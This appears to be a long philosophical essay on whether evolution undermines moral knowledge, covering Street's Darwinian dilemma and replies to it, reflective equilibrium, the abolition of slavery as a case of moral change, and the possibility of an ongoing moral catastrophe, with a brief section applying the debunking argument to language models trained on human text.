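The assumption about the tree kangaroos is factual, not moral. Whether an animal can suffer doesn't depend on whether people in a distant village eat it, so something other than evidence changed the participants' beliefs. The experiment doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, since both may have underestimated the animals' capacity to suffer. But biologists can study how animals respond to injury. A bias about facts is easier to correct than a bias about values, provided people want to correct it.

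The hardest biases to detect are constant ones. Someone who always puts her compatriots before foreigners may be consistent. Some philosophers would call this a prejudice, and others would say that she has special duties to her own country. Rewording the question won't settle this, because they disagree about whether nationality is morally relevant. If all humans had the same bias, perhaps because of our evolutionary history, there might not even be a disagreement to reveal it.

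Sinnott-Armstrong wants people to support their moral intuitions with independent arguments, but those arguments will usually need moral premises, and the same biases can affect how people judge those premises. An argument helps most when its premises are unlikely to be wrong for the same reasons as the intuition it supports.

Slaveholders could have found such an argument. Hardly any slaveholder would have agreed that it was acceptable to enslave him and his children. To avoid contradicting himself, he had to say that the people he owned were different in some way that mattered, usually that they were less intelligent, felt less pain or were happier as slaves. Those claims were false, and he could have learned much of that by listening to them.

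## Whether the evolutionary origin of morality undermines it

Natural selection could have given all humans the same moral bias. Parents who looked after their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, which may be why most people think they ought to look after their children. They would probably think so whether or not they had that duty.

According to evolutionary debunking arguments, moral beliefs lose their justification because natural selection shaped them without regard to moral truth. The philosopher Richard Joyce explained the idea with an imaginary pill that gives people beliefs. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, tell a version in which you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then find out someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. This doesn't show that the belief is false, and one species of baobab does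 grow wild in Australia. But you would no longer be justified in believing it until you had looked it up.

Applied to morality, the argument goes like this:

1. Natural selection strongly influenced which moral beliefs people have.
2. It favoured beliefs that led people to leave more descendants, whether or not those beliefs were true.
3. If you learn that a belief came from a process with no connection to its truth, you are not justified in keeping it unless you have independent evidence.
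4. People have no independent evidence for their moral beliefs.
5. So their moral beliefs are not justified.

Premise 4 makes the moral case worse than the pill case. You can look up baobabs in a botany book, whose author probably didn't take the pill, but everyone who has written about ethics shares the same evolutionary history.

### How much evolution explains

The best-known version of the argument is in Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She lists judgements that people make in very different cultures, for example that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should return favours. She then considers the opposite of each. A creature that thought it should harm whoever had helped it would not have many descendants, and hardly anyone thinks this. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some inclination to help a chimpanzee that has groomed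 them or shared its food.

In Street's account, selection worked on crude tendencies that our ancestors had before they had language, and these tendencies influence the beliefs that people reach through upbringing and reflection. She doesn't claim that people inherit the beliefs themselves, such as the belief that favours deserve a return. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, we would presumably have different views about infanticide. She admits that the details are speculative.

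Some moral change has little to do with evolution. American attitudes towards women and racial minorities have changed a great deal in 150 years, which is too fast for natural selection to explain. But as Horn points out, this doesn't show that evolution has no influence on morality, just as personality differences between identical twins don't show that genes have no influence on personality. So premise 1 is plausible for the broad outlines of morality and weaker for particular beliefs, such as the belief that slavery is wrong.

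### Street's dilemma

Street asks moral realists how the pressures of natural selection are related to the moral truths they believe in. If they answer that there is no relation, then forming moral beliefs has been like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Our moral beliefs might be true, but only by luck.

A realist can object that evolution alone doesn't determine people's values, because people reflect on their values and change them. Street replies that people judge some of their values by others, so if most of the values they started with were wrong, they have been relying on mostly wrong values to make corrections.

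The realist could answer instead that selection favoured people who could recognise moral truths. Derek Parfit suggested that responding to reasons may have been our special advantage, as speed was the cheetah's. Street treats this answer as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a simpler one, that people who thought they should care for their children did so, and more of their children survived as a result.

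The hypothesis that moral beliefs evolved because they helped people survive and reproduce is simpler than the hypothesis that they evolved because they were true, since it doesn't need any moral truths. It is also clearer, because we know why noticing a predator helps people survive, but not why noticing a moral truth would. And it explains beliefs that most realists think are false. For example, people everywhere tend to favour their own group, which would have directed their help to relatives and to those likely to return it. Realists who think this favouritism is wrong can't say that it evolved because it is right.

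Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, finds a gap in this explanation. If moral beliefs were useful only because they moved people to act, it is unclear why our ancestors didn't evolve only the urges to act, which would have required fewer resources. This is a good question for biologists, but it helps realists only if moral beliefs were more useful when they were true, and nobody has shown that.

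Berker also notes that Street dismisses scepticism as implausible without arguing against it. Her dilemma therefore shows at most that either realism is false or people know very little about morality, and a sceptic would accept the second option.

### Reasoning as a by-product

The ability to do astrophysics gave our prehistoric ancestors no reproductive advantage. It is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, and moral insight might be one too.

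Street answers that recognising moral truths would take a specialised ability, and that such abilities, like eyes, don't appear by accident. But general intelligence seems to be enough. People can use it to see that two of their beliefs conflict, or that slaveholders were wrong about how much the people they enslaved could feel. It can also lead them to conclusions that natural selection would hardly have favoured, such as that they should send money to strangers on another continent.

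But reasoning needs premises to start from. Physicists could build on our ancestors' crude beliefs about moving objects, which were roughly right because people who misjudged a falling rock got hurt. The by-product reply doesn't explain why anyone's first moral premises would have been roughly right.

### Third-factor replies

On third-factor accounts, some further fact explains why moral beliefs match moral truths. Berker introduces these accounts with an example like this. A friend tells you on Monday that she will stay at home on Tuesday, and she does. Her intention explains both your belief on Monday and her staying at home, though neither caused the other.

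Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, thinks the realist's real task is to explain this match. His explanation goes roughly like this:

1. Survival is good, at least usually.
2. Selection favoured people who did things that helped them and their families survive.
3. People are more likely to do what they believe is good, so selection favoured believing that such actions are good.
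4. Because survival is good, such actions usually are good.
5. So selection pushed people towards moral beliefs that are largely true.

Moral truths don't have to cause anything in this account, so non-naturalists could use it too.

Critics object to the first step. Selection would have led people to believe that survival is good even if it weren't, and Enoch relies on that belief to show that selection led people to the truth. Intelligent insects could have evolved to care only about the hive and to think an individual's survival is worthless in itself. Their philosophers could argue that serving the hive is good, that selection favoured insects who believed this, and that insects are therefore lucky to have largely true moral beliefs. This is the same argument as Enoch's, but he and the insects can't both be right. The blog post *Moral lottery* (2011) quotes Street's comparison of the realist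 to someone who insists, without evidence, that she has won the New York Lottery.

Parfit thought the critics were asking for something impossible. Katzke's *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers* quotes a passage in which Parfit imagines a despot who demands that someone prove a clock is right without assuming anything about what time it is. Nobody could do this, but that wouldn't be a reason to doubt the clock. Similarly, nobody can show that the senses are reliable without using them. The philosopher Katia Vavova concludes that giving up every belief we couldn't defend independently would mean giving up nearly all of them.

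Street accepts that any defence of eyesight relies on eyesight, but she thinks such a defence can still explain why accurate eyesight was useful, since creatures that failed to see predators got eaten. Enoch describes what selection favoured and adds that it was good, but he doesn't explain why accurate moral beliefs would have been useful.

Third-factor accounts therefore do only part of what realists want. If someone already has good grounds for believing that survival is good, such an account can explain why it is no coincidence that she is right. But it gives no grounds to someone who has none, such as one of the insects.

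To show that selection led people astray, though, debunkers must themselves make the moral assumption that what is right is not always what spreads our genes. Vavova argues that if they may assume this, realists may assume that survival is good. If nobody may rely on any moral belief, debunkers have no grounds for thinking that selection misled anyone. Katzke replies that Street only needs realists to accept the assumption, and nearly all of them do. That is fair, but it shows only that realists must give up at least one of their beliefs. They could give up premise 3 of the debunking argument, at least for beliefs as basic as the belief that suffering is bad.

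The Harvard course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out the common response that if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. Street thinks her argument probably does extend to belief. But then whether it gives someone a reason to doubt realism would depend on that person's own attitudes, which is awkward for an argument meant to convince realists.

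### Street's own view

Street thinks we should adopt a stance-dependent view in place of realism, not become sceptics. On this view, what people have reason to do depends on what they would accept in reflective equilibrium, the state reached by adjusting judgements about cases and general principles until they fit together. Selection made people hate breaking their bones, and they still hate it when they examine this attitude in the light of their other values. On Street's view, that is why breaking a bone is bad for them, so it is no surprise that they believe it is bad.

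Parfit pressed Street about a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who enjoys torturing people and whose values are perfectly consistent. Street accepts that, on her view, this Caligula is making no mistake. Katzke quotes her as granting that some "conceivable agents have reason to exterminate an ethnic group or enslave a race", though she adds that most real people have no such reason.

If she is right, the planter's son was mistaken about slavery only if his other values, properly thought through, implied that it was wrong. They may well have, since he would have objected to being a slave himself. But most people think slavery was wrong because of what it did to the people he enslaved, regardless of what he valued.

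Berker argues that Street's dilemma also applies to her own view. Enoch relies on a judgement that survival makes actions good, and Street relies on a judgement that coherent attitudes give people reasons. Selection may have influenced both judgements. Street replies that an alien with completely different values could reach her view from the same considerations. Berker doubts this, because she uses her own judgements to reach it, such as judgements about when pain gives someone a reason.

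### Debunking some beliefs and keeping others

Dale and Saad consider global debunking arguments, which target all moral beliefs and are perhaps the least plausible kind of debunking argument. When an argument would overturn so much of what we believe, it can be more reasonable to doubt the argument than to give up the beliefs. Local arguments target only a few moral beliefs, so people can still reason with the rest.

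The psychologist Joshua Greene applies an evolutionary debunking argument to cases like Push and Switch. He thinks people condemn pushing a man to his death because of an emotional alarm that evolved when killing meant attacking someone at close range, and that diverting a vehicle from a distance doesn't set it off. Greene concludes that we should put less trust in deontological intuitions, the intuitions that certain acts are wrong whatever good they would do.

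His argument requires the moral judgement that killing by hand is no worse than killing from a distance. Most people in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment agreed. But anyone who agrees already has a reason to distrust the alarm, so its evolutionary history adds little. The belief that five deaths are worse than one presumably has an evolutionary history too.

As Hauskeller (2015) explains on his blog, Henry Sidgwick thought reason requires each of us to pursue our own good and also the good of everyone, but gives no way to choose when the two conflict. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012), de Lazari-Radek and Singer use evolution to resolve this conflict. They argue that natural selection easily explains why people care about themselves, but that it is hard to see how it could have favoured equal concern for everyone, including strangers who will never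 reciprocate. They conclude that evolution undermines the support for egoism but not for impartial concern.

Guy Kahane objects in *Evolution and impartiality* that this argument proves too much. Selection also explains why people think suffering is bad. If the explanation discredits egoism, it discredits that belief as well, and an impartial person would have to stop counting suffering as bad. Egoists can also use any defence that saves the belief about suffering. Andes (2019) adds in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* that impartial benevolence is open to debunking too. Crisp (2025) revisits the argument in an article with the same title as the original and also reaches a more sceptical view.

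De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that anyone with a burnt hand can feel that pain is bad, without any help from evolution. Street replies that after certain drugs or operations, some patients report having the same sensation as before but no longer minding it. If that sensation is still pain, it doesn't seem bad for them. If it isn't, then a sensation is pain only when the person minds it, so its badness depends on that person's attitude.

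A realist can accept that pain is bad only because of how it feels to the person who has it, since it could still be bad whatever anyone believes about it. The belief that one's own pain is bad would then be unusually secure. Concluding that other people's pain is bad takes another step, though it would be strange if only one's own pain mattered.

### The argument from disagreement

Debunkers try to explain why people share so many values. Other sceptics infer from persistent moral disagreement that there are no moral truths. The two arguments can be consistent, because people may share values but disagree about how to apply or rank them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that people in all cultures value fairness, loyalty and helping others. Nearly everyone would pull a drowning toddler out of a shallow pond, for example, but people start to disagree about whether to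 help when the toddler belongs to an enemy tribe.

Capital punishment is a good test of the rival explanations, which are factual error, distorted judgement and complexity. People disagree about whether executions deter murder, and some of them must be wrong. A condemned prisoner or a victim's brother may find it hard to judge the matter fairly. And if whether a punishment is wrong depends entirely on its effects on a whole society, the question may be as hard as the economic questions that take longest to settle.

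These explanations account for many disagreements, but some people who agree that executions deter nobody still disagree about whether they are justified, because one side thinks only death fits the crime of murder. A realist can use the evolutionary argument to explain part of this disagreement. Selection probably gave people a taste for revenge that has little to do with what wrongdoers deserve, and if so, the disagreement comes partly from distorted judgement. Supporters of execution can reply that their opponents' mercy evolved as well.

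John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argue that some moral disagreements would survive even if everyone were well informed and impartial. For example, white men in the American South are more likely than northerners to approve of violence in response to an insult, and no obvious factual mistake explains the difference. This is reasonable evidence that some moral questions have no single right answer. But Enoch points out in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism* that realists only have to claim that some moral truths are objective. They could accept that there is no objective answer about violence in response to insults and still hold that slavery is objectively wrong.

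### Which beliefs are most exposed

The moral beliefs most vulnerable to the evolutionary challenge are those that natural selection would explain just as well if they were false, and that have little other support. One is the belief that our own group deserves better treatment, and another is probably the belief that people who hurt us should suffer for it. The belief that we have duties to our own children is a less clear case. Selection explains it just as easily, but children also tend to do better when particular adults are responsible for them, and even an impartial stranger could accept that as a reason for these duties.

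The belief that one's own pain is bad seems to be among the least vulnerable to evolutionary debunking. So does the principle that we should treat two cases alike unless there is a relevant difference between them, since we rely on similar principles in reasoning about anything. The belief that we should care about distant strangers is also hard to explain by selection, which makes it less likely that people would hold it even if it were false. But this doesn't show that the belief is true, since selection wouldn't have favoured the belief that everyone ought to starve either.

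The belief that slavery is wrong holds up fairly well against the evolutionary objection. The tendency to favour one's own group helped slaveholders accept slavery, and natural selection doesn't obviously explain why their descendants condemned it. The belief still depends on the premise that it is bad for people to suffer and to be at someone else's mercy. A sceptic can doubt that premise too, but would then have to doubt nearly everything else in ethics.

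### A mind that learned from human text

Language models did not evolve by natural selection, but developers train them to predict text that people wrote, and then usually adjust them until people approve of their answers. If a model calls slavery wrong, we can explain this by what people wrote and approved of, without mentioning whether slavery is wrong.

Street thinks her dilemma arises for natural selection and for any other cause that had a large enough influence on moral beliefs, provided that scientists can explain the influence better without moral truths than with them. An AI's training seems to meet both conditions. An AI that learned from human text would therefore escape the argument about natural selection but face the same argument about its training. It would also pick up from the text many of the tendencies that selection gave the writers.

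A language model trained on human writing can inherit people's moral errors, but if people have some moral knowledge, it could learn that too, as a child can from a good teacher. It might also detect where the writers contradict one another, and it has no children of its own to favour. Developers could try to avoid human errors by training a system on no human text, but they would still have to decide what to reward it for, and that decision would depend on their own moral beliefs.

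## How moral beliefs are corrected, and what the record shows

Everyone who thinks about ethics has to start from the moral beliefs they already hold, including developers who decide what to reward an AI system for. The best-known method for improving those beliefs is to look for reflective equilibrium, the fit between judgements and principles that Street's view of reasons relies on. The American philosopher John Rawls named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

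### Reflective equilibrium and the drowning child

The method works roughly like this:

1. Drop the moral judgements you have an obvious reason to distrust. Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium* mentions judgements that change over time, that you have little confidence in or that you made while distraught. Rawls called the rest considered judgements.
2. Look for principles that would account for your considered judgements.
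3. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, give up whichever you have less reason to believe, and keep going until nothing conflicts.
4. Check the result against everything else you believe, including rival moral theories and what scientists have found out about people and societies.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people have considered judgements at every level of generality. These can be judgements about particular cases or general claims such as "suffering is bad".

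In 1972 Peter Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. You can save the child, but doing so will ruin your clothes. Nearly everyone thinks you must wade in. Most people also think you may buy new clothes instead of giving the money to a charity that saves children abroad.

Singer proposed the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. This accounts for the judgement about the pond but conflicts with the one about the charity, since new clothes matter much less than a child's life.

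You could try to keep both judgements by narrowing the principle, so that you only have to help people who are near you, or only when nobody else can. But if you could save a child in another country by pressing a button that ruined your clothes, it seems you should press it. And if ten people were standing round the pond doing nothing, you would still have to wade in.

Singer's principle is harder to accept in other cases, though. Suppose a child falls into the pond every few minutes for the rest of your life. The principle seems to require you to give up your job, your friends and most of your sleep to keep pulling children out. Many people doubt that morality demands this much. They might prefer a weaker principle, on which we must make real sacrifices to save others but may keep part of our lives for ourselves.

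Facts from outside ethics also matter. Saving a life through a good charity usually costs thousands of dollars, so the right comparison is with a pond where wading in would cost you that much. Natural selection would have given our ancestors little concern for people they never met, which is a reason to distrust the feeling that distant children matter less. Someone who started with the two ordinary judgements would probably conclude that she should give a good deal more than she does, without knowing exactly how much.

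### Whether the method only tidies up prejudice

Ellis and McBrayer (2019), in *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium*, discuss what they call the garbage-in, garbage-out objection. If reflective equilibrium has no principled reason to trust some judgements over others, a person who starts with bad judgements will end up with a bad theory. The philosopher Richard Brandt similarly objected that making beliefs fit together doesn't support them unless we already had some reason to hold them.

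Singer also rejects the method. As T. R. Edward (2023) summarises his view, a theory that follows from self-evident propositions is true however many of our intuitions it conflicts with. If so, we shouldn't weaken a self-evident principle because it conflicts with our intuitions about a pond where there are always more children to save.

But finding a principle self-evident is also a judgement, and people can be wrong about very general judgements, as mathematicians were about sets. Carl Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that we have little choice but to appeal to human judgement of some kind, because nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts. This shows that Singer relies on judgement too, but it doesn't show that anyone's judgements are good. To argue that they are, a defender of reflective equilibrium could use Michael Huemer's principle that we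 have some justification for believing what seems true until we find grounds for doubt. The rest of the method then consists largely of looking for such grounds.

People who start with different moral beliefs can still end with different ones. Sarah McGrath and Thomas Kelly imagine someone whose considered judgements include a duty to kill people at random from time to time. He could make the rest of his beliefs fit this one, as Street's Caligula could with his love of torture. The review *Moral Knowledge* (2021) reports that McGrath considers reflective equilibrium both too weak a method and too demanding. It is certainly demanding, since most people who know that slavery is wrong have never used anything like it.

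Real disagreements usually start from more common ground than this. The planter's son and the abolitionist agreed that it was wrong to enslave an innocent Englishman, and much of their disagreement was about what Africans were like. If the planter's son had followed the procedure honestly, he would have had to find out what they were like, but someone who lives off slaves has a strong motive to stop before he learns the answer.

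### Learning and losing moral knowledge

McGrath thinks people get moral knowledge in many ways besides reflective equilibrium. Luciana Ceri's review of McGrath's book *Moral Knowledge*, which has the same title as the book, divides its main hypothesis into two parts: any source of knowledge about the ordinary world is also a possible source of moral knowledge, and attempts to gain and keep moral knowledge can fail in all the ways that attempts to gain and keep ordinary knowledge can. Phillips (2020), in another review with that title, notes that McGrath treats this as a working hypothesis and doesn't defend it systematically.

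If she is right, a child can learn from her mother that stealing is wrong, much as she learns that Paris is in France. A man who thinks flogging does no serious harm can learn otherwise by watching a flogging. David Hume would say that the man also needs the premise that serious harm matters to conclude that flogging is wrong. But an astronomer also needs premises to conclude that a dot of light is a planet, and we still say she learns by observation.

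People can also lose moral knowledge. In the 1780s many leading Virginians, including Jefferson, called slavery an evil. In 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina called it "a positive good", and by then some southern postmasters were refusing to deliver abolitionist pamphlets. If the earlier generation knew slavery was wrong, many of their grandchildren lacked that knowledge, and censorship is a common way for societies to lose knowledge of any kind.

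The comparison with ordinary knowledge is weaker when we choose whom to trust. We can test a weather forecaster by checking the forecasts against the weather, but we have to rely on other moral judgements to test a moral adviser, which is the calibration problem.

### How slavery lost its defenders

Arguments against slavery existed long before they had much effect. Aristotle was already answering people who thought it contrary to nature. The historian Robert Fogel therefore exaggerated when he wrote that slavery "stood above criticism for 3,000 years", a line the Sentience Institute quotes. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery that appealed to the Golden Rule, but Philadelphia's Quakers did not forbid members to own slaves until 1776.

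According to *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023), for most of the eighteenth century, most Britons who thought about the slave trade at all saw it as a fact of life that could not be changed. In the late 1780s, a small group of London activists began campaigning against it, and the campaign spread faster than anyone could have predicted.

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown says the campaign against the slave trade began when it did broadly because of the American Revolution and its aftermath. During the revolution, Britons mocked American slaveholders who complained of tyranny, and Americans pointed out that Britons were shipping the slaves. Opposing the trade became a way for Britons to show that they deserved their good opinion of themselves. More people had a reason to heed the Golden Rule in 1787 than in 1688, although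 it was no truer than before.

The campaigners then publicized evidence about the slave trade. Thomas Clarkson interviewed sailors and collected shackles and thumbscrews. Supporters printed a diagram of a slave ship that showed more than 400 people lying side by side in its hold. Olaudah Equiano, who had been a slave, published his life story in 1789.

John Newton, a former slave-ship captain who became a clergyman and wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", described what he had seen of the slave trade. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* notes that Newton was deeply religious but had no moral scruples about the trade until abolitionists began to challenge it seriously. His case suggests that knowing the facts was not enough. Newton had better evidence than almost anyone in Britain, but he needed other people's objections to see that the trade was wrong.

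In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade, but it took another 15 years to ban the trade. The trade was still profitable when Britain banned it, so Britain did not simply give up a failing business. But interests helped decide the timing. In 1806 abolitionists won a ban on supplying slaves to foreign colonies, which they presented as a way to hurt Britain's enemies in the war with France, and the full ban followed in 1807.

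*Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis 2017) treats the ban on the slave trade and the later ban on slavery as separate outcomes to explain. Parliament passed the ban on slavery in 1833, after a large uprising by enslaved people in Jamaica and an electoral reform that removed many of the planters' allies from the House of Commons. It paid slave-owners £20 million in compensation and gave the people they had enslaved nothing.

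Elsewhere force played a bigger part. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rebelled in 1791, defeated Napoleon's army and founded Haiti in 1804. In the United States, slavery ended through a civil war. Abraham Lincoln fought it to preserve the Union, and he freed most of the slaves partly to help win it.

*Moral bias and corrective practices* (Anderson, 2015) finds that traditional arguments such as the Golden Rule were largely ineffective in the American case. Anderson thinks power biases the people who have it, so thought experiments alone rarely correct them. One country isn't enough to establish this in general, and argument and petitions seem to have had more effect in Britain. But her explanation fits the slaveholders, who knew the Golden Rule and avoided applying it to slaves by insisting that they were different.

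*The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) describes emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as "experiments in living". Planters wanted to know whether free workers would grow as much sugar. In Jamaica sugar production fell, and many planters concluded that emancipation had failed. But it fell partly because many freed people left the plantations to farm their own land, which was a success by their standards. Anderson argues that such disputes over the terms of labour were critical in shaping what people understood by freedom. She also argues that people are more likely to notice biases when everyone affected can help interpret the result.

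Arguments against slavery came first, and a political crisis then made people receptive to them. Testimony spread the movement, while interests and force strongly influenced when the law changed. Many people probably changed their minds only after the law did. This history doesn't mean that the modern belief is right only by luck. A woman who goes to the doctor only because her husband nags her can still learn that she has diabetes. But victory in a war could have entrenched slavery just as firmly, so the evidence that slavery is wrong has to come from what people learned during these events rather than from who won.

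### Convergence on liberal values

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) argues that the end of slavery is part of a trend toward liberalism that supports moral realism. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects their dignity and opposes gratuitous violence. He also cites the abolition of torture in much of the world, votes for women, the spread of democracy, and a fall in Europe's murder rate from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today.

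These changes happened too fast for natural selection to explain them. Huemer also thinks culture alone doesn't explain them, because they happened in many countries, on many issues and in one consistent direction. If factories made slavery unprofitable and something unrelated made torture unpopular, it would be a coincidence that both happened at the same time. He thinks the changes happened because some people are slightly less biased than others and can recognize moral mistakes that their neighbours miss. John Locke, for example, defended toleration for other religions but not for atheists. Once people had accepted religious toleration, it was easier for someone else to argue for extending it.

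Scientists from different countries converge on the same age for the Earth because they have evidence about it, and Huemer thinks something similar has happened in ethics. But agreement between countries is weaker evidence if they copied or coerced one another. In 1850 British warships seized slave ships in Brazilian harbours, and Brazil banned the trade within months. Countries negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights after one side had won a world war. A hundred countries with the same law may therefore provide fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence, as happens when judges copy the first vote.

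Changes on different issues also share causes. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that rising wealth explains the variation in values much better than the theory that the world is slowly learning moral truths. Safer and richer people may simply be less attracted to violence. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants argues that abolitionists succeeded only once wage labour offered a practical alternative to slavery. Huemer could answer that people may need wealth and security to think clearly about morality, as they need telescopes to do astronomy. That is possible, but then the historical trend no longer favours his explanation over the economic one.

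Recent history fits the pattern less well. Huemer wrote that democracy appeared "poised to take over the globe". According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), 41% of the world's population lived in countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, compared with 9% in 2005. The share living under autocracies rose from 50% to 74%, a figure that UTS's *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026) puts at six billion people. (India's reclassification accounts for much of the rise.)

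People who live under autocracies may not approve of them, so surveys of values are a better test. The World Values Survey has covered more than 400,000 people in 76 countries since 1981, and values in those countries have moved further apart, especially on tolerance and obedience. The share of Australians who called obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. This makes the long-term trend weaker evidence for realism than Huemer suggests, although forty years is short compared with the centuries he has in mind, and hardly anyone has moved back towards slavery. Chance may also have played a large part, since the world might have converged on the Axis powers' values if they had won the Second World War.

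### Progress without a destination

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), explain both the progress and the reversals. They think evolution gave people the capacity to develop quite different moralities depending on their circumstances. People tend to treat outsiders as threats when they face disease, scarcity or hostile neighbours, but they can extend moral concern to strangers, other races and even animals when they are safe and have decent institutions. Buchanan and Powell also count it as progress when people stop condemning things that were never wrong, such as lending money at interest.

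Huemer objects to explanations of this kind by pointing out that aristocrats were rich and secure but still oppressed everyone else. Buchanan and Powell can reply that security makes an inclusive morality possible, but people still have to build it. Their account implies that moral progress is fragile, because a politician who persuades voters that foreigners carry disease can recreate in their minds some of the conditions that made morality less inclusive.

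Philip Kitcher's *The Ethical Project* (2011) tries to explain moral progress without assuming that there were moral truths to discover. Kitcher thinks our ancestors invented ethics to deal with failures of altruism, the fights and resentments that arose when members of a small group ignored one another's needs. He thinks we make moral progress by solving such problems better. Engineers have improved ships for centuries without getting closer to a perfect ship, and Kitcher thinks ethics can improve in the same way. Hanno Sauer's *Moral Teleology* similarly argues that cultural evolution explains moral progress and that moral realism does not.

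But slavery solved a problem too, since planters needed cheap labour. Kitcher can reply that it did so by ignoring the slaves' needs, and that ethics exists to fix such failures. But he must then assume that the slaves' needs count. A realist would call that a moral truth, and Kitcher has not shown that people could recognise progress without it.

### Judging the past by present values

Any society that judged history by its own values would find that history had been improving. A planter in 1850 could have seen British emancipation as moral decline. It is therefore circular to call abolition progress on the grounds that people today oppose slavery.

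Huemer agrees that we shouldn't assume our moral beliefs are correct and then conclude that our culture is good at finding moral truths. He compares the belief that slavery is wrong with the belief that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Most people believe the Earth is that old because experts told them, and in most societies trusting the experts would have led them to a myth about its origins. They still know the Earth's age because their own experts used a reliable method. Huemer thinks children who learn from their parents that slavery is wrong can likewise know it if their society arrived at the belief reliably.

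A defender of abolition can argue from standards that slaveholders also accepted, much as geologists can defend their method without mentioning their opinion of the Earth's age. Slaveholders agreed that false beliefs lead to bad decisions, and many of their beliefs about slaves were false. They agreed that nobody should be the judge in his own lawsuit, yet they decided what they owed to the people whose labour made them rich. And they could go on believing that slaves were contented only by not asking them, whereas abolitionists could hold their view without silencing the planters.

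These standards still include some moral assumptions, and they would not persuade a planter who rejected them all. But they can also count against present beliefs. People today know little about the lives of the animals they eat, benefit from not knowing and seldom hear from anyone who speaks for them, so our descendants may have good reason to condemn us. The charge of circularity is more serious for changes such as the growing acceptance of assisted dying, where each side knows the facts and has listened to the other.

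### The catastrophe nobody has noticed

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that our society is probably doing something terrible without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society share responsibility, and gives slavery and the Holocaust as examples.

Williams first argues from past moral errors, as Bentham's Bulldog also does. The Romans, for example, congratulated themselves on having given up human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams finds it hard to believe that his own generation, whose parents grew up with racial segregation, is the first to get everything right.

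His other argument doesn't depend on history. Suppose there are 15 practices that might be catastrophic, and we are 95% confident about each that it isn't. If the questions are independent, the probability that none of them is a catastrophe is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46.

We should think it slightly more likely than not that at least one of our current practices is a moral catastrophe. Williams's candidates include prisons, world poverty and the slaughter of about a hundred million pigs a year in the United States. Some candidates conflict with each other. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, abortion is a catastrophe, but if they have no moral significance, then perhaps a million women a year are changing the course of their lives by continuing pregnancies because their culture falsely taught them that abortion is wrong.

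The figure of 46% depends heavily on the assumptions. If a single bias caused all our possible mistakes, so that we were wrong about all 15 practices or none, the probability of no catastrophe would be 95%. If at most one of the 15 could be wrong, it would be 25%. If the questions were independent and we were 99% confident about each, it would be 86%. But Williams thinks a full list would be much longer than 15, and some of his candidates are more than 5% likely to be catastrophes. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, treats factory farming as an actual catastrophe, not a possible one.

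Williams addresses moral realists because he thinks anti-realists can deny that a whole society could be unknowingly wrong. Some anti-realists can still accept a version of his argument. On Street's view, for instance, people can be wrong about what their own values imply.

We can't avoid every possible catastrophe by playing safe, because a country can fight too many wars or too few. Williams therefore recommends learning faster and staying able to change course, for example by writing laws that expire unless legislators renew them. The US Congress did the opposite in 1861, when it passed a constitutional amendment that would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery, though too few states ratified it. Williams also thinks some measures are worth considering that are alarming, such as refocusing medicine on keeping people productive, and away from prolonging the lives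 or relieving the suffering of the old and dying. He admits that extreme measures might themselves be mistakes that later generations have to reverse.

His argument from history can't give us reason to doubt all our moral beliefs equally, since it counts Roman slavery as a mistake.

### What people know

If error theory is true, nobody has any moral knowledge. But the arguments against moral knowledge don't establish error theory, and if it is false, some moral claims are much better candidates for knowledge than others. The best candidates have several different kinds of support, people still accept them when they are reworded, and their acceptance doesn't depend on silencing anyone.

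"Slavery is wrong" is one of these. So are the claims that severe suffering is bad for whoever suffers it, that torturing someone for fun is wrong, and that the colour of a person's skin doesn't make her pain matter less. We can reasonably say that people know these things, even though nobody could prove them to someone as cruel as Caligula. The claim that we should save a stranger's life when doing so requires very little sacrifice is almost as secure.

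People know much less about how far such claims extend. Most would agree that it is wrong to hurt an animal for no reason, but nobody can say with much confidence how to weigh a pig's pain against the pleasure of eating it. We can't say exactly how much of our income we owe to strangers. When people agree on all the facts about executions but disagree about what murderers deserve, neither side has a good claim to know it is right.

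General moral theories are in a worse position. Philosophers are split between consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and each theory conflicts with judgements that seem more secure than the theory itself. In population ethics, nobody knows which of Arrhenius's conflicting claims to give up.

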